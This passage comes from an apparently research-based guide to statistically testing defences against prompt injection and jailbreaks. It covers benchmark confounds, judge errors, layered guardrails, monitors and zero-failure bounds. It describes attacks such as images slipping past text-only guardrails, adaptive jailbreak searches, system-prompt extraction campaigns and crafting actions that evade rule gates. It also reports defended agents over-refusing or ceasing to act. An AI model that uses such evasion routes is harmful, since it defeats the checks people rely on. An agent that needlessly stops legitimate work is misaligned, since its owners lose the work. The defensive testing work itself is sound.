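Sorting the tools alphabetically makes the order stable but introduces a bias. In ASB, attackers' tool names begin with a capital letter and legitimate tool names are lowercase. Computers normally sort capitals first, so the attacker's tool goes to the top of the list. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 48.2% with the sorted list and 29.5% with the reversed one, a difference of about 19 points. The rate was about 6.5 points higher with the sorted list on two other models and differed by at most 2.5 points on the remaining four.

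A tester who sorts the tools in one condition but not the other could mistake the effect of tool order for an effect of the defence. Using the same order in both conditions prevents this, but the measured effect may then apply only to that order.

The server can also affect results. On another set of attacks, two copies of the same server software with identical settings gave different results in 116 of 397 cases. When Bounite and Iklassov used models through commercial services, repeating a run changed 13.8% of the ASB results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. A tester who cannot control the server can alternate defended and undefended runs, so that changes in the service affect both conditions about equally.

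Order can also affect a defence that is itself a model, such as the second model some developers use to approve or block each action an agent proposes. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven such models the evidence for 98 proposed actions in several different orders. Six of the models changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. Asking a model three times in random orders and accepting only unanimous answers almost eliminated contradictory decisions, but the models failed to reach a unanimous answer on 5% to 65% of the actions.

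### The margin test

Bounite and Iklassov call their method for dealing with these settings TARE, short for Testing Attribution of Reported Effects. Its margin test asks whether an incidental setting could have produced the whole measured effect. The tester runs each condition twice, with a different seed each time, and counts the cases whose results change:

margin = share of results that change without the defence + share that change with it

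The test attributes the effect to the defence only if the effect is larger than the margin under both seeds.

ASB includes a sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama 3.1 8B, changing the seed altered 59 of 400 results without the defence and 44 of 400 with it. If all 103 changes had shifted the measured effect in the same direction, they would have moved it by 25.8 percentage points (103/400). The defence lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under the other, both far less than that maximum shift.

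The researchers applied the test to 18 combinations of a defence and a model, and five effects passed. The table shows three that passed and two that failed. Instructional prevention is a warning placed around the task, and delimiters are markers placed around it.

| Defence and target model | Change in attack success rate under each seed | Margin | Attributed to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional prevention, Mistral Nemo 12B | −26.2 and −25.1 points | 6.2 points | Yes |
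| Instructional prevention, Llama 3.1 8B | −23.0 and −21.2 | 20.2 | Yes |
| Delimiters, Qwen3 8B | +18.0 and +20.5 | 8.0 | Yes, but attacks succeeded more often |
| Sandwich, Qwen3 32B | −18.5 and −16.0 | 21.0 | No |
| Sandwich, Llama 3.1 8B | −4.5 and −1.8 | 25.8 | No |

The margin test can miss large, real effects because it assumes the worst case. On Qwen3 32B, the sandwich defence lowered the success rate by at least 16 points, while the undefended rate varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. The effect still failed the test because changing the seed altered about 10% of the individual results in each condition.

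The margin can also be too small, because other settings may change more results than the seed does. On Llama 3.1 8B, reversing the sorted tool list changed 93 results, while changing the seed changed 59. An effect larger than the margin may still come from another difference between the conditions that the tester never varied.

### Averaging over several orders

To detect smaller effects, the tester can put the tools in a random order for each case and repeat the whole test with several orderings. TARE computes each ordering from a recorded random key so others can reproduce it. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed no longer altered any result on any of the seven models.

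A different key still changes some results, but averaging over keys reduces this variation. If a share D of the results differ between two keys, the standard deviation of the average attack success rate is

SD = √( D / (2nK) )

where n is the number of cases and K is the number of keys. The formula assumes that cases vary independently. On Llama 3.1 8B, D was 13.6%, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points for one key and 0.5 for six.

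Bounite and Iklassov checked how well averaging works by planting effects of known size. They took twelve undefended runs of a model, split them at random into two groups of six, and marked a random set of cases as failures in every run of one group. They compared the groups with a randomisation test. Twelve runs can be split into two groups of six in 924 ways, and the p-value is the share of these splits with a difference at least as large as the measured one.

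| Planted effect on Llama 3.1 8B | Detected with six runs per condition | Detected with one run per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 100% of 2,000 replicates | 29.5% |
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% |

The researchers used McNemar's test for the single runs. By the formula above, a 3-point effect is 1.6 standard errors with one run per condition and about four with six. The improvement therefore comes from six times as many runs, each with a different order. The percentages are only illustrative, because all 2,000 replicates reuse the same twelve runs.

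The real sandwich defence gives better evidence that averaging is useful. Bounite and Iklassov ran Llama 3.1 8B with and without it under the same eight new keys, and chose the analysis beforehand. The attack success rate was lower with the defence under all eight keys, by 4.8 points on average, an effect the margin test had missed. If the defence had no effect, all eight differences would have the same sign with probability 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. Correcting for testing two models raises the p-value to 0.016.

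### Errors by the judge

If a judge correctly recognises a share TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes (the false positive rate), then on average

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. Attacks succeed 50% of the time on both systems, and the judge labels 80% of the answers from each correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge detects 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, these rates are 90% and 30%.

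Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often misread one model's safe answers as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. A defence could create the same problem by changing how a model words its answers. For instance, a warning might make the model's refusals longer, and a judge might mistake long refusals for compliance.

If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by the difference between the judge's true positive rate and its false positive rate. For example, if the office assistant's judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, the measured effect is 80% of the true effect.

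| Target model | True rates without and with the filter | Measured rates | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% model | 40% and 20% | 42% and 26% | 16 points |
| 10% model | 10% and 5% | 18% and 14% | 4 points |
| 1% model | 1% and 0.5% | 10.8% and 10.4% | 0.4 points |

More than nine in ten recorded successes on the 1% model are false, so the measured rate hardly changes when the filter halves the true rate. False positives are therefore especially damaging in tests on resistant models.

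To check the judge, the tester can label a random sample of results from each condition by hand, without knowing which condition they came from. If the error rates differ between conditions, the tester can correct each measured rate separately:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The test cases also have to fit the definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Only one of ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's rules. On questions like these, a defence that refuses harmless requests would appear more effective than one that answers them.

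Changing the judge can greatly change a test's result even when every answer stays the same. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested the judges in Garak, a widely used program that attacks language models automatically. Most of Garak's judges look for fixed words or patterns. The researchers collected about 23,000 answers from three models and had both Garak's judges and a language model, Grok 4.1, judge them. The two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

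A third judge, GPT-5.2, served as the reference for measuring which judge was more accurate. Grok agreed with it on 89% of answers in the 22 unstable categories, compared with 72% for Garak's own judges. But Garak's judges did better in four categories, so a language model is not always the better choice. A majority vote among three language models was slightly less accurate than Grok alone.

Erez and colleagues estimate that judge errors could move a category's attack success rate by up to 33 points in either direction in the worst case, where all the errors in the category go the same way. The reference labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. The study did not compare defended and undefended models, so it does not show how much a defence's measured effect would change with the judge.

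### Crashed and rejected runs

If a run crashes before the model acts, many test programs record it as a failed attack because no attack succeeded. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the messages were in the wrong format, so the model server rejected all 400 requests before any reached a model. ASB reported an attack success rate of 0% for each of these runs.

The problem is harder to notice when a defence makes only some runs fail. On Mistral Nemo 12B, adding delimiters caused the server to reject 64 to 71 of the 400 requests, compared with 4 without them. ASB reported success rates of 30.5% without the defence and 30.0% with it, so the defence seemed to make no difference. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 35.6%.

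TARE gives runs that did not complete a third verdict, "inconclusive", and leaves them out of the success rate. The remaining cases may be easier or harder to attack than the missing ones, so the tester should also calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. In one test with delimiters, attacks succeeded in 120 of 329 completed cases, or 36.5%. If all 71 missing attacks had failed, the rate would have been 30.0%, and if all had succeeded, it would have been 47.8%. When the missing runs could reverse the conclusion, the tester should fix the fault and run them again.

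### Defences that block everything

The office assistant's filter halves the attack success rate, but a filter that withheld half of all emails at random would do the same. To distinguish the two filters, the test must also measure how often each one withholds legitimate emails.

Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) found an extreme example in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, which tested defences against false claims planted in web pages. A model answered 247 search questions from a set of pages. In the attacked condition, one of the pages contained a false claim. One defence, NeMo Self-Check, had the model check whether its draft answer followed from the pages, and replaced the answer with a refusal if it did not.

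With Meta's Llama 4 Scout as the target, this defence lowered the attack success rate from 54.7% to 0.4%. When no page contained a planted claim, it still blocked 98.4% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 1.8%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the blocking to a mismatch between the model and the format of the checking prompt, and they excluded the result from their averages. With Qwen 3.5 as the target, the defence blocked few questions and did not reliably pick out the attacked ones. It blocked 12 of the 247 questions when there was no attack and 8 when there was one.

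A defence can also make an agent stop working without blocking anything. On Mistral Nemo 12B, instructional prevention had the largest reduction that passed the margin test, but the agent used tools in only 40.8% of cases, down from 94.6%. Of the 110 attacks that the defence stopped, 76 (69%) ended without a tool call because the agent wrote a plan instead of acting. Across the four reductions that passed the margin test, the share of stopped attacks that ended without a tool call ranged from 35% to 69%.

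Inaction explains at most part of the effect on Mistral Nemo. In the cases where the agent still used a tool, the attack success rate fell from 32.8% to 11.9%. With delimiters on Qwen3.5 9B, the rate in such cases went from 24.5% to 26.0%, so the overall reduction seems to come entirely from the agent acting less often. These comparisons are only suggestive, since a defended agent may act in different cases from an undefended one.

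An agent that does nothing is safe from many attacks but useless to its owner. On Llama 3.1 8B, instructional prevention cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 50.5% to 17.0%. The tester should report this share next to the attack success rate.

### The guardrail's own share of the refusals

A guardrail is a separate filter that checks requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. When a system with a guardrail refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail or the model may be responsible. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately. This is easy for a tester, because a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message, and the model never answers. The guardrail's share is

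share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, was tested in front of two open models that accept text and images. In some conditions the attacker disguised the harmful requests, for example as programming exercises. Each condition had 100 requests.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
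|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% figure could not occur in real use, because a deployed guardrail never receives the request without its disguise. But a tester can easily give a guardrail the original request by mistake if the test data contain both versions. Compared with no guardrail, WildGuard lowered the attack success rate by 38 to 59 percentage points when given the original request, but by only 9 to 20 points when given what the attacker sent.

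The same mistake affected a test of ECSO, a defence that has a model check its answer and rewrite it if necessary. The largest reduction that Zhang and colleagues measured shrank from 63 points to 3 when the defence received only the attacker's version. They also examined the code of several other test programs and found that the data format often makes this mistake easy to make, but they found no published result that the mistake had inflated.

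The guardrail's share does not measure how many attacks it prevented, since the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. Only a run without the guardrail can show how many it prevented. The share is still useful as a warning, because a guardrail that blocked nothing cannot have caused the refusals, however safe the whole system appears. The attributed defence rate that Shen and colleagues reported for their chatbot platform serves the same purpose.

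### Attack routes the test left out

The office assistant's filter scans the text of incoming emails. If the tester puts every attack in that text, the test does not measure what happens when an attacker hides an instruction in a picture or an attached file.

Zhang and colleagues sent the same 100 undisguised harmful requests as ordinary text and as pictures of that text. WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but these two text-only guardrails blocked none of the pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, blocked 99 requests in each format.

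The text-only guardrails also let through all 200 harmless requests that the researchers sent as pictures. The guardrails never receive the image, so their decision is the same whatever it contains. Stronger text attacks would not have revealed this gap.

The gap can also be hard to see if the target model refuses most requests on its own. Qwen3-VL 8B did, and attacks by picture succeeded only 6% of the time without a guardrail and 4% with either text-only guardrail. The gap was obvious on Pixtral 12B, which answered many of the same requests. Attacks by picture succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guardrails, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

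An average over several attack routes can hide one that the defence doesn't protect. If half of the attacks arrive as text and half as pictures, a guardrail that stops all of the text attacks and none of the picture attacks will appear to halve the attack success rate. An attacker who notices the gap will send only pictures. The tester should list every route by which outside content reaches the model, including web pages, files and tool descriptions, and report the defence's effect on each one.

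### Control runs

A few extra runs can catch most of these problems:

- **An exact repeat.** Run the undefended condition twice with nothing changed, to measure how much the results vary without any defence.
- **A change of incidental settings.** Repeat both conditions with a different tool order or seed. To detect a small effect, average over about eight random orders and use the same ones in both conditions.
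- **Legitimate tasks without attacks.** Run these with and without the defence, and compare how many tasks the system completes and how many it blocks.
- **Random blocking.** Replace the filter with one that withholds the same share of all messages at random. A useful filter should stop more attacks than this one.
- **A second judgement.** Have a person or a different judge grade a random sample of the same results from each condition.
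- **Every attack route.** Send comparable attacks by each route, with and without the defence, and give the defence only the information it would have in real use.

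## Testing several layers of defence

Developers rarely rely on a single defence. Suppose the office assistant now has three layers: the filter on incoming mail, a warning in its system prompt to ignore instructions found in emails, and a rule that a person must approve any attachment sent to an outside address. The tester wants to know how well the layers work together and whether each one is worth keeping.

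### Four designs

| Design | Conditions for L layers | 3 layers | 7 layers | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer alone, plus no defence | L + 1 | 4 | 8 | Whether a layer works by itself |
| Full stack, plus no defence | 2 | 2 | 2 | How much the whole system helps |
| Full stack, then with one layer removed at a time | L + 1 | 4 | 8 | What each layer adds to the others |
| All combinations | 2ᴸ | 8 | 128 | How each layer's effect depends on the others |

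Suppose that, on the 40% model, the filter lets through half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the warning lets through three quarters, and the approval rule lets through 1%, whichever other layers are on.

| Layers switched on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Filter | 20% |
| Warning | 30% |
| Approval | 0.4% |
| Filter and warning | 15% |
| Filter and approval | 0.2% |
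| Warning and approval | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.15% |

Ablation means removing one layer and measuring what changes. Here, removing the approval rule raises the success rate from 0.15% to 15%, but removing the filter raises it only to 0.3%, and removing the warning only to 0.2%. With 100 emails per condition, the tester would probably see no successful attacks in any condition that includes the approval rule, and might conclude that the filter and the warning are useless. This is a floor effect caused by the strong approval rule rather than by a resistant model.

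The tester would need about 15,700 emails per condition to detect the filter's effect with all the other layers on, but only 118 with the approval rule off and the warning on. The weaker layers still matter, because the person who approves attachments may one day approve one without reading the request.

Ablation can also make two useful layers look useless. If two filters stop the same half of all attacks, the success rate on the 40% model is 20% with either filter or both. Removing one filter therefore leaves the rate at 20%, although removing both would raise it to 40%. Testing each layer alone would show that both filters work, so testers should use both designs. Together, the designs cover all eight combinations of three layers, and for seven layers they require 16 of the 128 possible combinations.

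Testing every combination of layers uses the runs efficiently, because each layer is present in half of the conditions and the tester can compare them with the other half. But a layer's average effect may not match its effect in any real system. In the example, the filter lowers the success rate by 8.8 percentage points on average, but by 20 when it is the only layer and by 0.15 in the full stack.

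### An output filter in long campaigns

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine defence settings in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, and one layer hid the effect of the rest. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells the AI testing tools that the paper recommends.

The target was a chatbot with three secrets in its system prompt, such as a database access code. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the model's safety filters off. The attacker used the same model to write ten attacks per round, basing new attacks on the five most successful ones and the chatbot's replies. A program scored each reply, adding 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each passage of at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak.

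In the table, "broken" means a score of at least 0.9, the value of all three secrets.

| Defence | After 25 rounds | In longer campaigns of up to 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole system prompt leaked | Not run |
| Screening of user messages | Partial leaks | Broken in round 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | Partial leaks | Broken in round 49 |
| Tags around the user's message | Partial leaks | Broken in round 84 |
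| Priority levels for instructions | Partial leaks | Broken in round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Partial leaks | Broken in round 277 |
| Output filter, which blocks replies containing text from the system prompt | No leaks | No leaks |
| All of these layers | No leaks | No leaks |
| All layers except the output filter | Not reported | 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, none scoring above 0.10 |

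Short campaigns made several defences look much better than they were. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the worst score was 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277. Scores usually stayed near zero and then jumped in a single round, so the jump was hard to predict from early scores. The exact order of the five broken defences is less certain, because Deep and colleagues report only one long campaign for each.

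The output filter had no leaks either alone or with all the other layers, so comparing those two settings cannot show what the other layers add. Their effect is visible when the filter is removed from the full stack. This produced 23 leaks, all scoring below 0.30, which means the scoring program found no secret in any of the 5,000 replies. Each of the other layers broke within 2,770 attacks when used alone, so they seem to work considerably better together.

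The output filter's perfect record is partly a result of how the test was scored. The filter and the scoring program both look for exact text, so both could miss a secret that was reworded or encoded. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The tester needs a judge that works differently from the defence, such as a person who reads a sample of the replies.

The researchers ran the 500-round campaign three times for each of the two settings that include the output filter. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six campaigns of 5,000 attacks each make 30,000. With either total, the results can only put an upper limit on the leak rate.

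In tests of three undefended models with their normal safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, which was for a reply containing all three secrets. But each model was both attacker and target, so Claude may have been a more resistant target, a weaker attacker or both.

### How often two layers miss the same attack

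A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through. If two layers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of attacks that get past both is

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + r√( m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂) )

where r is the correlation between their misses on the same attacks. For two layers that each miss 10%, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%.

| Correlation | Attacks that get past both | Share of one layer's misses that the other also misses |
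|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer stops almost half of the attacks that get past the first, but a developer who assumed the layers were independent would expect it to stop nine tenths.

Two layers can have correlated misses without sharing a flaw, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose a fifth of all attacks are subtle, and each layer misses half of the subtle attacks and none of the crude ones. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. If the layers fail independently on subtle attacks, a quarter of those attacks, or 5% of all attacks, get past both layers. The layers' misses still have a correlation of 0.44 across all attacks. An attacker who sends only subtle attacks will get 25% of them past both layers.

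The correlation between two layers' misses cannot reach 1 when their miss rates differ. For layers that miss 10% and 1% of attacks, the maximum is 0.30, reached when every attack that beats the stronger layer also beats the weaker one. The weaker layer then adds nothing, even though a correlation of 0.30 looks modest.

### Rule-based and model-based gates

A gate decides whether to allow each action an agent proposes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested how often different gates miss the same dangerous actions. One gate compares the text of an action with 174 patterns, and four others are language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the gates should have blocked.

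| Pair of gates | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

By the formula above, the two models' misses have a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing judges from different companies did not make their misses independent. In a further test on 431 of the actions, a DeepSeek model's misses had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with those of the other four judges, but only 0.06 with those of the rules.

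A gate's miss rate when tested alone did not predict how much it added to a stack. Extra rules for cloud systems lowered the rule gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that a set of three judges had missed. A request for human review counts as a miss in these figures but as a catch in the table.

Counting requests for human review as catches can change a test's results. One judge, GPT-5.5, flagged 47 of the 560 actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% when these counted as catches and 9.8% when they did not. Yang found that this choice reversed five conclusions in the study. The tester should decide before the test whether a person will be available to handle these requests.

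The results do not establish that rules and models fail independently. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from a negative association between their failures to a strong positive one. Yang also developed the rule gate, and all the actions came from the same project. On dangerous commands collected by another team, the failures of paired rules and models were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

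No attacker adapted to the gates either. An attacker who knows the rules' patterns can write an action that matches none of them, leaving the model as the only working gate. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems and related tools.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used adaptive attacks in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak, and tried to make it answer 100 harmful requests. A search program combined stock sentences into prompts and adapted the prompts to each safeguard separately.

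The researchers then checked whether attacks on different safeguards succeeded on the same requests. Some requests are easier to get answered than others even without a safeguard, so the researchers also ran the search three times against the undefended model. The average correlation between pairs of these undefended runs was 0.62.

The guard is a separate model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. Correlations between pairs of the other six safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.03 above the average of the three undefended correlations, which differed from each other by up to 0.09. Without the undefended runs, a tester might have concluded that these six safeguards share a weakness.

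These correlations can't be used in the formula for joint misses, because each safeguard was tested on different prompts. When the researchers tested every safeguard on the same 800 prompts, two of them had a correlation of 1.00, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Running the undefended model on those prompts shows this, since its results are identical to theirs.

The search succeeded 74% of the time without a safeguard and 3% with only the guard. Only one of the other six safeguards detectably lowered the rate, to 65%. The full stack lowered it to 2%, too close to the guard's 3% to show whether the other safeguards helped. The researchers therefore removed the guard from the stack and attacked again, and 57% of the attacks succeeded.

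Separate tests of the six safeguards had overestimated how well they would work together. The search had beaten all six, one at a time, on 47% of requests, which is lower than its success rate against the six combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards, but randomness in the search may explain much of it. If two undefended runs each had a 74% success rate, with a correlation of 0.62 between them, both would succeed on only 67% of requests. That is a 7-point gap with no safeguards to interact. The gaps were similar, at 7 to 9 points, when the researchers tested four pairs of safeguards as small stacks.

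The guard's own result depended on the attacker. The researchers also attacked with a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. It tried about 24 prompts per request, while the search program tried about 720.

| Attacker | Success without a safeguard | Success with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Search program | 74% | 3% |
| Language model | 22% | 19% |

The guard lowered the search program's success rate by 71 percentage points but the language model's by only 3. The 95% interval for the smaller drop is about −3.5 to 9.5 points if the attempts were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the language model's attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed without it. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard, because the researchers started the searches against the guard from prompts they had already found when attacking the undefended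 model.

Adding layers also made the system much less useful. The undefended model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Testers should therefore also run harmless requests through the full stack.

### Testing in stages

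A strong first layer leaves few attacks to test the next one on. If the office assistant's filter passed only 1% of hostile emails, a test with 2,000 emails would leave about 20 for the layer behind it. If 2 of those 20 got past that layer too, its measured miss rate would be 10%, but with a 95% interval of 3% to 30%.

The tester can get a better estimate by testing in stages. Running the filter alone is cheap, so the tester puts 20,000 emails through it and then runs the full assistant only on the 200 or so that pass. If 20 of those get past the next layer, the interval narrows to between 7% and 15%. The estimated share of emails that get past both layers is

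share that pass the filter × share of those that also pass the next layer = 1% × 10% = 0.1%

This multiplication is valid even when the layers' misses are correlated, because the second rate comes only from emails that passed the filter. With more than two layers, the tester must measure each rate on attacks that passed all the earlier layers. Multiplying rates measured on all attacks gives the right answer only when the misses are uncorrelated. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this method gives a combined miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 5.5%.

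The next layer must also receive the emails as the filter leaves them, since some filters delete or change part of a message. If the tester runs only some of the emails that pass, choosing them at random avoids biasing the estimate. An attacker who rewrites an email to beat the next layer has to send the new version through the filter again.

Multiplying the attack success rates themselves usually gives the wrong answer. On the 40% model, attacks succeed 20% of the time with only the filter and 30% with only the warning. The product is 6%, but the rate with both defences is 15%. Each single-defence rate already includes the model's own resistance to attacks, so multiplying them counts that resistance twice.

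Multiplying an attacker's campaign success rates against individual layers does not give the success rate against the layers combined. Suppose two independent layers each miss 10% of attempts. An attacker with 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting past a given layer at least once, and multiplying the chances for the two layers gives 77%. But the same attempt has to get past both layers, and the chance of that happening at least once in 20 attempts is only 18%.

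A tester who logs each layer's decisions during an ordinary test of the full system can calculate how often attacks get past each layer. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports such a log for a monitor that allows only the actions a user's task requires. In 156 attacks on each of two open models, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action 64% of the time and the larger one 84%. The monitor let through 2 of these actions from the smaller model and 12 from the larger one, or about 2% and 9% of those proposed.

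All 14 came from one of the 13 tasks, in which the attacker wanted the agent to put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. On the larger model, the monitor missed all 12 attacks on that task and none on the others. Its miss rate therefore depends almost entirely on how many attacks of this kind the test includes.

### Simulated and measured layers

When a defence has many layers, simulating them takes far fewer resources than running every combination on a real model, but the results depend on how the tester assumes each layer behaves. The same paper simulated 14 defence settings. It assumed that a model becomes steadily more likely to obey as attacks get stronger, and that a warning divides the odds of obeying by about 4.5. It also assumed that warnings and detectors become less effective as an attacker keeps trying.

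The researchers checked the first two assumptions on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the small open model used in the 24-sample test of a warning described earlier. They tried attacks at six assumed strengths.

| Assumed strength of the attack | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the warning | 4% | 21% | 50% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Attack success with the warning | 0% | 17% | 46% | 4% | 8% | 0% |

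The success rate rises up to level 2 and then falls sharply, which contradicts the assumed curve (p is about 10⁻⁹). The levels were different kinds of attack, and the supposedly stronger ones did not work better on this model. But only about half of the outputs at the two highest levels were readable tool calls, so the low rates there may not reflect resistance.

The warning also had less effect than was assumed in the simulation. Across all six levels, 20 of 144 attacks succeeded without it and 18 of 144 with it. If the effect had been as large as assumed, only about 6 would have succeeded with the warning.

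The researchers then ran the full set of tasks on this model and a larger version with 7 billion parameters. The table compares the simulated and measured chances of a successful attack within ten attempts. The detector is the same model asked to look for attacks.

| Defence | Simulated | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 100% | 91% | 85% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 100% | 84% | 60% |
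| Spotlighting and detector | 99.8% | 38% | 0% |
| Monitor | 7.7% | 8% | 8% |

The simulation came fairly close for the warning alone but was badly wrong about the detector. The 38% is uncertain, with an interval of 15% to 61%. The researchers also calculated the ten-attempt rates from single attempts, assuming the attempts were independent.

The simulated attacker adapted, but the real attacks came from a fixed set, so the measured rates are not evidence for or against the assumption that detectors become less effective against a persistent attacker. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on other detectors suggest that the rates for this detector could rise considerably.

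The close match for the monitor is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge decides whether an action was unauthorised using the monitor's list of permitted actions. A mistake in that list would affect the monitor and the judge in the same way, as with the output filter and its scoring program.

The results for human approval come only from the simulation, which assumed that a reviewer initially misses 10% of harmful requests, and more as requests accumulate. Without a monitor, a fully compromised model that kept asking always got a severe action approved. Automatically refusing every request after the first in a session lowered its success rate to 17%. Real reviewers may miss more or fewer harmful requests than the simulation assumed. The office assistant's developer should therefore test the approval rule before relying on it, using the people who will do the approving and a realistic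 mix of harmless and harmful requests.

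## What a test with no failures shows

With all three layers on, attacks on the 40% model succeed 0.15% of the time, so a test with 100 hostile emails has an 86% chance of recording no successful attacks. A system that failed ten times as often would still have a 22% chance of the same result. A test with no failures therefore cannot show that a system never fails, but it can rule out failure rates so high that the test would almost certainly have recorded at least one failure.

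### The upper limit after zero failures

A failure here means that the system fails, so an attack succeeds. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

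| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 129 | 2.30% | 2.33% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

This limit is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% above its upper end, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n. That is why the guard that let through none of 320 harmful prompts had a limit of 1.2% rather than 0.9%.

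The limit also depends on what the tester counts as a trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component once for each set of operating conditions gives no false alarms in 54 trials and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper bases its conclusion on the 20 components. The highest acceptable rate, set before the test, was 20%.

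### No successes in 129 browser environments

Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5 also had no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal, but noted that the attack success rate was zero only with auto mode on. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, scans incoming data for injected instructions and blocks actions that look dangerous.

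With auto mode on, Anthropic recorded no successes in 1,290 attempts, ten in each of the 129 environments. If each environment counts as one trial, the upper limit on the success rate is 2.3%, or about one environment in 43. If each attempt counts as one trial and all attempts are independent, the limit is 0.23%.

The attempts were probably far from independent. Without safeguards and with thinking on, 3.70% of attempts (about 48) succeeded, all in just 11 environments. Independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded in about 41 environments. The limit of 2.3% is therefore safer to quote. It also covers single attempts, because the share of attempts that succeed cannot be higher than the share of environments with at least one success.

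Anthropic ran the test once with thinking on and once with thinking off, and neither run had a failure. The two runs used the same environments, so it would be a mistake to combine them and count 258 trials.

The test is much better evidence that the safeguards help than that they never fail. Attackers broke 11 environments with the safeguards off and none with them on (McNemar's test, p = 0.001). But if the true rate of successful attacks with safeguards on were 1%, the test would still have had a 27% chance of finding none.

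### How often a risky system passes

A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 0.999⁵²⁰ = 59% chance of passing a 520-trial test without a failure. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs

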